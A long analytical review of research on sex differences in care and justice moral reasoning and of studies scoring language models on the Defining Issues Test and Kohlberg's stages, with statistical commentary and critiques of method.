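In 1988, Donenberg and Hoffman used Lyons's coding to analyse how 69 middle-class children and adolescents from the American Midwest discussed abstract and interpersonal dilemmas. The girls emphasised care significantly more than justice, while the boys used the two about equally. In this group, Lyons's claim that each sex has a typical orientation held only for the girls.

Donenberg and Hoffman also scored the children on Kohlberg's stages and found no significant sex difference, even though the girls raised more care considerations than justice ones. This is some evidence against the combined claim that females reason more from care and that the scale penalises them for it, although a sample of 69 is too small to rule out a modest penalty.

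On the interpersonal dilemmas, older participants relied more on justice and younger ones more on care. This fits Kohlberg's order of stages, in which people think about those close to them before they think about society. But it doesn't show that justice is the more mature orientation, since the difference may come from schools teaching children to talk about rules and rights.

### The choice of problem

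Studies of people's own dilemmas continued to produce conflicting results. Gilligan and Jane Attanucci wrote in 1988, according to Sochting, that without the women, the focus on care would almost have vanished from their study. Critics of such studies objected to their sample sizes, loss of participants, and confounding of age with sex. A team led by Walker, who had written the 1984 review of stage scores, found in 1987 that women used care more than men on only two of Kohlberg's nine dilemmas. On real-life dilemmas, the difference appeared only among parents in middle adulthood, and it disappeared when the team compared people who had described similar problems.

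Wark tested that last point more fully. She scored her 110 undergraduates, half of them women, for care as well as for moral maturity. Each discussed Kohlberg's dilemmas, a real conflict that did not involve them directly, and a real conflict with someone important to them. Women and men did not differ significantly in their use of care in the first two cases, but on the personal conflicts the women averaged 69% care and the men 39%.

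Wark then looked at what the conflicts were about and found that more women than men had described conflicts of care, over matters such as responsibility for someone or betrayal in a relationship. More men than women had described conflicts between care and justice, such as whether to report a friend who had cheated in an exam. Within each type of conflict, women and men used care to about the same extent, so the 30-point gap came mainly from differences in the problems the students had described.

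This result is strong, but it has two difficulties. Wark classified the conflicts from the students' own accounts, using the same ideas of care and justice that she used to score their judgments. If a woman sees her quarrel with a friend as a betrayal and a man sees his as a matter of honesty, Wark might put the two quarrels in different categories even though the same thing had happened. Her comparison would then have removed the difference that interested Gilligan, who was studying how people define a moral problem.

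Wark's second study partly answers this objection. She gave 30 men and 30 women the same short descriptions of conflicts, based on the types that students had reported in her first study. Men and women gave similar ratings of how much each conflict involved care and justice and how much it was a moral concern. They were also equally likely to have experienced such conflicts and equally willing to discuss them. The only difference was that women rated one care conflict as more significant than men did. Women and men seem to see much the same issues in a problem once someone else has described it. Wark still couldn't fully explain why the women in her first study had reported more care conflicts.

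One possible explanation is a difference in power. Sochting reports Rachel Hare-Mustin's argument that when men and women deal with each other, men tend to appeal to rules and women to care, but when mothers deal with their children, the mothers appeal to rules and the children to care. On this view, a person's orientation depends on who has more power, and women would have more care conflicts to report if they were more often in the weaker position. This is plausible, but neither Wark nor Rothbart's team measured power.

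Wark also compared care reasoning with moral maturity. On Kohlberg's dilemmas, the men who used more care reasoning tended to have lower stage scores (a correlation of −0.56), but there was no relationship among the women. If Kohlberg's scale undervalued care in this sample, it therefore did so for the men. On the personal conflicts, people of both sexes who used more care reasoning tended to have higher stage scores.

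Rothbart's team, Donenberg and Hoffman, and Wark all studied young people in the United States or Canada. Stack's interviews in the rural South, where women and men spoke about morality in similar terms, suggest that the results may not be the same everywhere.

### Jaffee and Hyde's meta-analysis

*Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, a meta-analysis by Jaffee and Hyde (2000), combined the quantitative research and found an average effect size *d* of −0.28 for care and 0.19 for justice. Researchers in this field usually subtract the female average from the male one (Hyde, 2014), so the minus sign means that women scored higher on care. Both differences were in the direction Gilligan had described, and Jaffee and Hyde called both small.

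They also tested whether features of the studies, known as moderators, could explain why some researchers found larger differences than others. Together, the moderators accounted for 16% of the variance between studies in effect sizes for care and 17% for justice. Some of the remaining variance was presumably chance, since small samples give erratic results. Testing moderators of this kind could also miss what Wark found. If everyone in a study describes a personal conflict, comparing that study with others won't reveal that the women and men in it chose different kinds of conflict.

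To see what the effect sizes mean, assume that women's and men's scores both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with the same spread. Let Φ(*x*) be the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and ignore the sign of *d*. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at a distance of *d*/2 from each, and the area they share consists of two equal tails:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−*d*/2).

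For care, this is 2 × Φ(−0.14) = 2 × 0.444, or about 89%.

One can also ask how often a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man. The difference between their scores has an average of *d* standard deviations and a spread of √2, so

probability = Φ(*d*/√2).

For care, this is Φ(0.198), or about 58%.

| Orientation | Higher average | *d*, ignoring sign | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring sex scores higher |
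|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Women | 0.28 | 89% | 58% |
| Justice | Men | 0.19 | 92% | 55% |

A randomly chosen woman scores higher on care than a randomly chosen man 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no sex difference. Sex accounts for about 2% of the variation in care scores and 1% in justice scores.

The difference is more noticeable at the extremes. If 10% of men score above some high level of care, about 16% of women do. Someone who thinks mainly of the most caring people she knows may therefore overestimate how much the sexes differ, even if her memory is accurate.

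Jaffee and Hyde concluded that their findings did not strongly support the claim that women predominantly use care and men predominantly use justice, which seems right. The findings do weakly support Gilligan's more cautious statement that the care voice is associated with women but not confined to them. The average difference is too small to predict how a particular woman or man will think about a problem, and it gives no support to the idea that women have one morality and men another.

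### Noticing a moral problem, and refusing to do harm

Later meta-analyses covered two related traits. The first is moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. In Blum's example, an adult in the park shows it by noticing that a child is playing too roughly, which her companion misses. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combines 19 studies and reports an average difference of 0.25 in favour of women. By the same calculation as before, the distributions overlap by about 90%, and a random woman scores higher than a random man 57% of the time.

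The effect sizes in those studies had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so most of them must have favoured women. The difference did not depend on the participants' education, the test they took, or how the results were published. It is therefore small but fairly consistent. It lends some support to Gilligan's view that psychologists should study how people come to see a moral problem, as well as how they reason about one that an interviewer gives them. But moral sensitivity is not the same as care, because a person can also be quick to notice unfairness.

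The second trait concerns sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others. *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Levesque, 2015) describes Rebecca Friesdorf and her colleagues' analysis of 40 studies with 6,100 participants. In one of the dilemmas, townspeople are hiding from soldiers when a baby begins to cry. If nobody smothers it, the soldiers will find and kill everyone. A utilitarian would accept killing the baby, while a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, would refuse.

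Psychologists had often treated these as opposite ends of one scale. But a person who agrees to smother the baby may care a lot about saving lives, or may just be less troubled than most people by doing harm. Friesdorf's team separated the two with a method called process dissociation, which also uses dilemmas in which the harm would not be worth it. In those, a utilitarian and a deontologist would both refuse. Let *A* be the proportion of dilemmas in which a person refuses to do harm that would bring about a greater good, and *B* the proportion in which she refuses to do harm that would not. Then

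concern for outcomes = *B* − *A*

aversion to harm = *A* / (1 − concern for outcomes).

Suppose Anna refuses to do harm in 60% of the first kind of dilemma and 90% of the second, and Ben refuses in 30% and 60%. Both score 0.30 for concern for outcomes, because each is 30 percentage points more willing to do harm when it would do some good. But Anna's aversion to harm is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, and Ben's is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A researcher who used only the first kind of dilemma would have called Ben more utilitarian.

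Women and men differed much as Anna and Ben do in this invented example, though not necessarily by as much. They were about equally concerned with outcomes, but women were more reluctant to cause harm. Levesque presents this as a difference in emotional reasoning, but the method can't show that, because it scores what people accept or refuse and doesn't measure their feelings.

Reluctance to do harm could reflect either care or justice. Gilligan described the ethic of care at its highest level as a morality of nonviolence. But an exceptionless rule against killing is also the standard example of a perfect duty in Kant's sense, and Nunner-Winkler assigned perfect duties to the ethic of justice. A woman who refuses to smother the baby would get the same score whether she was thinking of the child in her arms or of a rule that binds everyone.

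## The first language models to take the Defining Issues Test, 2023–2024

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. A researcher can give it a questionnaire by typing in the story, the items and the instructions, then score the text it produces.

A language model has no sex, so its scores are not evidence about whether women and men reason differently. But a model can get the same score as a graduate student without having grown up or gone to college, which is relevant to what the tests measure.

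In 2023, Hyemin Han, an educational psychologist at the University of Alabama, gave a simplified DIT to the free version of ChatGPT. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (Han, 2023) reports the results. The test used three of the original stories: Heinz, the student newspaper and the escaped prisoner. ChatGPT answered eight questions about each story by choosing one of three reasons, one for each of Rest's schemas. It chose the postconventional reason 11 times out of 24, for a score of 45.83. This put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median score was 50.

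Han ran the test only once. Someone choosing reasons at random would average a score of 33 on this version and would pick at least 11 postconventional reasons about one time in seven, so the score alone does little to rule out guessing. ChatGPT's explanations are better evidence that it wasn't guessing, because they matched its choices. It cited the value of life to defend stealing the drug, and the need to uphold the law to defend reporting the prisoner.

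Han then asked ChatGPT to draw out the moral lessons of Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and use them to reconsider the prisoner's case. This time it answered that the neighbour should not report him. Han saw this as a sign of flexible learning. But it also means a researcher can change a model's answers by changing what comes earlier in the conversation, which makes it harder to treat a score as a fact about the model.

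### Seven models and nine dilemmas

Tanmay and colleagues at Microsoft ran a larger study and presented it at a workshop of the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They tested seven models. Five came from OpenAI: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), two releases of ChatGPT, and GPT-4. The others were Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama2-Chat.

They used five of the six original DIT stories. They left out the one about a doctor and a suffering patient because the developers' safety filters generally blocked the models from answering it. They also wrote four new dilemmas, partly because the DIT came out of a Western setting:

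- Monica has done most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be first author to improve her chances of getting into a PhD programme.
- Timmy, a software engineer, finds a bug that puts customers' data at risk. Fixing it would take four hours, and in two hours he is due to officiate at his best friend's wedding.
- Rajesh, a teacher, can rent a home in a vegetarian neighbourhood if he hides the fact that he eats meat.
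- Auroria, a country with advanced clean energy, has to decide whether to share its technology with a poorer neighbour that has treated it badly.

A second write-up, *Exploring Large Language Models' Cognitive Moral Development through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure. The prompt contained the story and its 12 items, then the DIT's three questions, which ask for an action, ratings and a ranking.

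The researchers put the 12 items in eight different orders and the three possible actions in all six orders, which gave 48 prompts for each dilemma. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero, so a model would give nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Most of the variation between runs must therefore have come from the order of the items and actions, which has no moral significance.

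### What random ranking would score

To interpret a P score, one has to know what a respondent would get by ranking items at random. Suppose that *a* of the 12 items in a story are post-conventional. Each of the four ranked places then has a probability of *a*/12 of going to one of them. The places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so

expected P score = 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × *a*/12 = 100*a*/12.

This gives 25 for three such items and 33.3 for four. The same item can't fill two places, but this doesn't affect the average.

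Random ranking gives a baseline score of 30.56 over the nine dilemmas, because 33 of the 108 items are post-conventional. American senior high school students average about 32 on the full test. Someone who compared a model's score only with the human norms could therefore mistake random ranking for moral reasoning at a high school level.

### Scores in English

GPT-3 averaged 29.84, slightly below the baseline. It couldn't handle the three questions in sequence, so Tanmay and colleagues gave it a shorter prompt that asked only for an action and the four most important items. It usually skipped the action. It often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 as most important, even after the researchers reordered the items. If the items are well shuffled, a respondent who always picks the same positions will score about the same as one who picks at random. GPT-3's score therefore shows that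 it couldn't do the task, and gives no information about its moral reasoning.

Text-davinci-002, which appears only in the second write-up, had a similar problem. When asked for the four most important items, it sometimes just listed 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the researchers couldn't get a reliable score for it.

GPT-4 scored highest, with 55.68. In Rest's norms, that falls between the averages for law students and for doctoral students in moral philosophy. Tanmay and colleagues compared it to a typical graduate student. The other models scored between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the second write-up, text-davinci-003 scored 43.56, and the older ChatGPT did better than the newer one. GPT-4's score there is 53.62, about two points lower than in the workshop paper, so small gaps between models don't mean much.

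Scores differ widely between dilemmas, which the averages don't show. A follow-up study, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), gives three models' English scores for each dilemma. The table shows these scores, rounded, and adds separate averages for the old and new dilemmas.

| Dilemma | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
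|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 46 | 46 | 64 |
| Student occupation | 56 | 53 | 57 |
| School newspaper | 53 | 48 | 87 |
| Webster (minority applicant) | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Escaped prisoner | 21 | 17 | 31 |
| Timmy | 71 | 68 | 68 |
| Rajesh | 61 | 69 | 41 |
| Monica | 46 | 60 | 64 |
| Auroria | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| Average, five original dilemmas | 39.6 | 38.4 | 55.6 |
| Average, four new dilemmas | 58.7 | 62.0 | 55.8 |
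| Average, all nine | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

All three models scored poorly on the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas. On the Prisoner dilemma, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat scored below 25, which suggests that they consistently favored items from other stages. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the models gave most weight there to Stage 4 considerations of law and order, much as ChatGPT had in Han's test. On the Webster dilemma, all three models answered that the employer should hire the minority applicant, but they gave most weight to items in the personal interest schema, which also includes concern for other people.

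GPT-4 scored 87, a high score for principled reasoning, on the story in which a principal wants to stop a student newspaper. On the story in which a neighbour recognises an escaped prisoner, it scored 31, little better than chance. Human respondents' scores also vary between stories, but a gap this large makes it hard to assign the model a single stage of moral development.

PaLM-2's average isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers only eight of the nine dilemmas, and leaving out a dilemma can change an average considerably. GPT-4's average, for example, would be 51.8 without the newspaper story and 58.8 without the prisoner. A fair comparison between PaLM-2 and another model would leave the dilemma missing from PaLM-2's average out of the other model's average too.

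Scores also varied widely between runs of the same dilemma. Averaging over 48 prompts makes a model's overall score more stable but can hide this variation. A model could average 55 by scoring about 55 every time or by scoring 30 on half the prompts and 80 on the others. In a person, the second pattern would suggest no settled view of which considerations mattered.

Developers have since replaced all seven models, and newer ones give far more uniform results. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classed 86% of the answers from 13 later models as Stage 5 or 6.

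### The same test in six languages

People sometimes judge a moral dilemma differently when they read it in a foreign language. For example, they are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, perhaps because a foreign language arouses less emotion. Khandelwal and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the first study, tested whether language also affects models. They gave the nine dilemmas to ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat and GPT-4 in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Hindi, again with 48 prompts for each dilemma.

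They used Google Translate to translate the dilemmas, and to translate the models' answers back into English for scoring. Native speakers checked the translated dilemmas and suggested small changes of style. Arabic had to be dropped because two of the models ran out of space before finishing their answers. Llama2-Chat has no Hindi score for a similar reason.

| Language | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
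|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 51.2 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 42.3 | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 39.1 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 25.6 | – | 42.4 |

GPT-4 scored highest in every language, and its scores varied least between languages. Llama2-Chat scored at least eight points lower in every other language than in English, and in Swahili it scored at the random baseline.

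ChatGPT's published Hindi average is too low because it counts a missing score for the Prisoner dilemma as zero. The average over the other eight dilemmas is 28.8, still no better than chance. Several of those eight scores are round numbers such as 10, 20 and 40. A single run always gives a multiple of 10, but an average of 48 runs rarely does, so these scores are probably based on only a few usable answers.

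The most obvious explanation for the differences is that developers had much more text in some languages than in others. A model that reads Swahili badly will misunderstand some items, and its ranking will be closer to random. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that a model may in effect treat English as its first language, translating the problem into English and the answer back. Llama2-Chat answered some Swahili and Chinese prompts in English. On this explanation, the low scores reflect poor reading and don't show that a model has a less developed morality in Swahili.

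Differences in the actions the models chose are harder to explain by a lack of training text, because they also appeared in languages with plenty of it. English and Spanish judgments tended to agree, while Russian ones differed most from the rest, especially for GPT-4 and Llama2-Chat. Khandelwal and colleagues speculated that the models had picked up the values of the societies where people speak each language. They pointed to the World Values Survey, which maps countries by their citizens' attitudes and places Russia far from the English-speaking countries. But the map also places Russia close to China, and the models' judgments in Russian and Chinese differed a lot. The researchers suggested, only as a possibility, that this difference depends on which side of a diagonal line across the map each country falls. With only six languages and nine dilemmas, it is easy to find such a line after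 the fact.

Some of the same researchers also tested whether models favour particular moral values when applying a stated ethical policy to a dilemma. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024), Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues found that the nature of this bias varied by language for every model, including GPT-4. So GPT-4's fairly even P scores across languages don't mean that it treated moral questions the same way in each one.

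### Had the models seen the answers?

People have discussed the Heinz dilemma in textbooks, lecture notes and web pages for half a century, often with sample answers for each stage. A model trained on that text could have learned which considerations count as advanced. The DIT items themselves are less widely available (Khandelwal and colleagues had to buy them from the University of Alabama), but many of the ideas behind them are public.

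This problem is hard to remove. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a model rewrite each post to remove the forum's style, then asked the model three times whether the rewritten post came from that forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. This filter is probably stricter than necessary, because a model may recognise a type of story without remembering the story itself. The result still suggests that changing the names and wording of Heinz's story would not be enough to make it new to a model.

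The four dilemmas that Tanmay's team wrote partly test whether familiarity raised the scores, because the models can't have seen them in training. If it did, the models should have done better on the old dilemmas. In English, GPT-4 did equally well on both sets, and ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat scored about 20 points higher on the new one. This is evidence that the models weren't simply reciting memorised answers, unless the new dilemmas were easier.

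GPT-4's scores in other languages complicate the picture. The table divides them into the same two sets.

| Language | GPT-4, five original dilemmas | GPT-4, four new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 |

In languages other than English, GPT-4's average on the original dilemmas fell by between 6 and 20 points, while its average on the new ones rose or fell by less than 5. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4 had benefited from English-language discussion of the original stories, whereas weaker reading of the other languages should have lowered its scores on both sets. Its score on the Heinz dilemma, probably the most discussed of the originals, fell from 64 in English to 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. However, the other two models don't show this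 pattern. In Chinese, both lost more on the new dilemmas than on the old ones. Familiarity may have helped GPT-4, but nine dilemmas are too few to establish that it did.

### New stories and human norms

The new dilemmas have their own weakness because their scores depend on the researchers' understanding of Kohlberg. Each of the four researchers wrote one dilemma and its items. They then assigned the items to stages separately and settled the final stages by consensus. Rest's group developed the DIT over decades, with data from thousands of people, but the four researchers had no human data to show whether people with more education ranked the new items differently.

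Some of the new items also make it easy to guess which answers score well. One asks whether Timmy will get a bonus or a promotion if he fixes the bug, and another whether he should "act according to his conscience and moral values of honesty and integrity". Rest, by contrast, had deliberately kept his items fragmentary. A model that has learned to favour words such as "conscience", "integrity" and "rights" could do well on Timmy's dilemma without weighing his customers' privacy against his promise to his friend. This could be one reason ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat did so much better on the new stories.

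The new dilemmas also complicate comparisons with people, because Rest's norms come from people who answered the original stories. On the five original dilemmas, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat averaged 40 and 38, very close to the adult average of about 40. On the new ones they averaged 59 and 62, not far below doctoral students in moral philosophy. Their combined scores of 48 and 49 are similar to those of law and medical students, but those students answered only the original stories. GPT-4's comparison with graduate students is safer because it scored 56 on the original dilemmas alone.

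Even there, GPT-4's average leaves out one of the original stories, the doctor dilemma, because filters blocked it. Including it might have raised or lowered the average. The filters were part of the system under test, so GPT-4's questionnaire was incomplete, as a person's would be if they refused to discuss euthanasia.

### What a model's score can support

GPT-4 scored 25 points above the random baseline over hundreds of prompts, with the items in different orders. A fixed preference for certain positions cannot easily explain that score, so the model must have been responding to what the items said. The results do not show whether it used the items to reason about the dilemma or recognised the kind of statement that educated people approve of. The DIT has the same difficulty with human respondents, but decades of studies link their P scores to education and behaviour. Researchers had no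 comparable evidence for language models in 2023.

The second explanation is plausible because of how developers train models. GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text, scored at chance, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings, scored well above it. Tanmay and colleagues thought this training had made models better at following instructions. They also suggested that the raters were mostly professionals, and that the models had come to answer as professionals do. If so, the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 partly reflects getting better at filling in a questionnaire and partly reflects the raters' preferences, neither of which is moral development in Kohlberg's sense.

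*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' answers on standard questionnaires about values and personality with the responses they favoured in written scenarios. The average rank correlations between the two were only 0.11 to 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Although the study did not include the DIT, whose items are at least about a particular case, the finding makes it risky to assume that a model with a high P score would use the same considerations when advising a user.

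Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a comparison of text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Text-davinci-003 was not a reliable guide to what people think is right, although it had scored 43.56 on the DIT, about the same as an American college student.

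Khandelwal and colleagues warned that GPT-4's score might lead people to use it for real ethical decisions, which they thought "could be very dangerous". They had tested only nine dilemmas and six languages, several of the stories reflected a Western point of view, and machine translation could have introduced errors. Monojit Choudhury, who worked on both studies, gave another reason for caution in *Machines and morality* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi he had joined. He said such systems may be more logical than people in some sense but also more biased towards certain values.

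Choudhury wanted models that could reason well from whatever values a user or developer gave them. The DIT is a poor test of that ability because it doesn't take the respondent's values as given. A model that reasoned from loyalty to family, or from the laws of a religious community, would receive a low P score however well it argued.

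## Stage scores of newer models and what they mean, 2025–2026

Newer models soon scored higher than GPT-4, whose P score on the Defining Issues Test was about 55. Researchers also began classifying answers that models gave in their own words, as Kohlberg's scorers had done with people's interviews. The newest models in these studies, such as ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and developers have released others since.

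### Questionnaire scores

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* (2025) reports how seven models did on the DIT-2 and on an Intermediate Concepts Measure for educational leaders, which covers moral problems specific to that profession. Unlike the DIT, the second test belongs to a family of tests that researchers can develop to order, according to the University of Alabama's *Measures of Ethical Development*.

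| Model | P score | N2 | Educational leaders' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.1 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.1 | 0.86 |
| Grok | 48 | 48.0 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.1 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.5 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.2 | 0.32 |

Claude's P score is higher than the average of 65 that Rest reported for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4 have the same P score, but ChatGPT-4o's N2 score is almost nine points higher because its ratings separated post-conventional items more sharply from personal interest items.

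No people took the tests alongside the models, so the comparison uses graduate-level P scores of 38.5 to 42.3 from other research. Those scores are well below the average of 50 for law and medical students in Rest's norms. ChatGPT-4o's score of 44 is therefore higher than the graduate-level scores from that research but matches the undergraduate level in Rest's norms.

All seven P scores are even numbers. A single run of the DIT-2 always gives an even number, because the five stories are worth 10 points each and the scorer doubles the total to get a score out of 100. An average of several runs usually wouldn't be even, so each model probably took the test only once.

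Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the DIT-2 to four chatbots ten times each in the last week of August 2025. ChatGPT 5 averaged 63.8, Claude 4 63.0, ChatGPT-4o 59.4 and Claude 4.1 57.6. Scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 3, and every chatbot clearly preferred post-conventional items.

ChatGPT-4o scored about 15 points higher here than in the seven-model study, although both used the DIT-2. Variation between runs is too small to easily explain the difference. OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies, or the researchers may have worded their prompts differently. Either way, a P score applies only to a particular model version and procedure, so a table that ranks models by scores from different studies could easily get the order wrong.

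In Han and Chua's comparison of old and new releases, the newer model didn't always score higher. ChatGPT 5 scored higher than ChatGPT-4o, but Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4. Han and Chua suggest that Anthropic had adjusted the newer Claude more often, but they didn't test this. They also write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than both Claude models on personal interest items, but in their own figures it scored lower (14.8, against 20.6 and 22.4 for the Claude models).

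### Models' estimates of their own stage

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Mistral 7B to assess their own moral reasoning. After describing Kohlberg's stages, they asked each model what percentage of its difficult moral decisions fell at each stage, and what the percentages were for the human population. The six models gave similar estimates, and all rated their own reasoning as more advanced than that of most people.

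These estimates are weak evidence of how the models reason. Kohlberg assigned stages based on how people reasoned about dilemmas such as Heinz's, rather than on their own estimates of their stage. Neuman and colleagues asked the models about Heinz but didn't assign stages to the answers. All six models recognised the dilemma, mentioned Kohlberg, and listed arguments for both sides. When pressed to choose, they all said that the theft was justified.

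The models' reasons differed more than their self-estimates. Claude's reason was that the right to life comes before property, which sounds like Stage 5. Perplexity's was that Heinz acted out of compassion and desperation, not malice or greed. A scorer might well place that at Stage 3, where good motives matter a lot.

### Fourteen models in the role of a teacher

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, used human scorers, which is rare in this research. With help from a language model and expert reviewers, they wrote 88 dilemmas about teaching, such as ones that set a pupil's confidentiality against school rules or loyalty to a colleague against the school's norms. They told 14 models to answer as a teacher would and explain why. Nine experts then voted on whether each answer was pre-conventional, conventional or post-conventional.

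Jiang and colleagues gave these levels the values 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them, so entirely conventional answers give a score of 2.00 and entirely post-conventional answers give 3.00. In English, nine of the models scored between 2.53 and 2.81. The other five (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B) scored between 1.97 and 2.00. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, those five scored between 2.84 and 2.93, while none of the other nine models' scores changed by more than 0.13.

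Jiang and colleagues thought that the models had absorbed cultural and ethical norms from their training data, since the five that improved so much all come from Chinese developers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest and smallest versions of Qwen2.5 that they tested gained almost a full level in Chinese while the middle one stayed where it was. Some feature of the five models' English answers, such as length or layout, may have led the experts to class them as conventional. One version of Qwen3-235B has identical scores in English and Chinese in all five categories of dilemma. That result also needs checking, since it would be a remarkable coincidence.

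The researchers also report that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored significantly higher in English than the other models. The advantage is hard to see in the overall scores. The seven reasoning models average 2.51 and the other seven 2.40, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored lowest. More convincingly, Qwen3-235B's English score rose from 2.68 to 2.81 when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode.

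Scores were somewhat lower on dilemmas about confidentiality and on dilemmas that set a caring atmosphere against a formal one. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a weak grasp of emotion. But an expert who follows Kohlberg will also tend to class reasons about relationships as conventional, however well the model understands the people involved.

### Thirteen models and six well-known dilemmas

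Kasat and colleagues drew the most sceptical conclusion from stage scores. They gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), and dilemmas about a lifeboat, a doctor telling the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They presented each dilemma in three ways. One prompt simply asked for a response, another told the model to reason step by step, and another told it to answer as a moral philosopher. With three responses to each prompt, the design allows for

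13 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 702 answers,

and Kasat and colleagues report more than 600.

The researchers used a model judge to score the answers. For each answer, the judge gave one of Kohlberg's six stages, a confidence level and an explanation. To check the method, they compared GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human percentages used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
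| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The judges placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. The average stage was 5.20 when the researchers asked directly, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when the model played a philosopher, but these differences were not statistically significant. Larger models tended to score higher, but size accounted for only 5% of the variance. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17.

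Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two were fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). In some models, however, the judges found Stage 5 or 6 reasons alongside choices the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling". It was most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least common in two large reasoning models.

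### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues argue that if models had really developed moral reasoning, the models' stages should vary with size and with the dilemma, and should come closer to the human distribution. Instead, they found high stages nearly everywhere. They conclude that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

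Kasat and colleagues think the cause is developers' use of ratings to train models further. Raters, whether people or other models, favour answers that mention human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so the model learns to use such language whenever it is given a moral dilemma. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results and accept that only a study of the models' internal workings could establish it.

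Their main evidence about the cause is a comparison with Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming. They say it had less training of this kind, a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores. But its average stage score was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than those of six other models, including GPT-4o and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. It may use fewer moral words, but its stage scores do not support their explanation. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings.

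A model may not have to develop as people do. Kohlberg's sequence describes how human beings come to reason from principles, and a model has no childhood in which to pass through the earlier stages. An argument about Heinz can be sound however the arguer learned to make it. It is also not obvious that a good reasoner should resemble the average adult, since a calculator that made as many mistakes as most people would be a worse calculator. Neuman and colleagues similarly suggest that effective moral reasoning might arise in systems built very differently from human minds.

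I think this reply succeeds against the argument from human development, but it doesn't show that models reason well.

Kohlberg held that people who reach a later stage can resolve moral conflicts they could not resolve before. A model that had learned only the vocabulary of Stage 5 could not resolve them. To test for this ability, researchers have to examine how a model's arguments apply to particular cases.

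The comparison between models of different sizes could not have shown development. Ministral 8B, for example, is not an earlier version of DeepSeek R1, since different companies built them in different ways. To look for a developmental sequence, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training.

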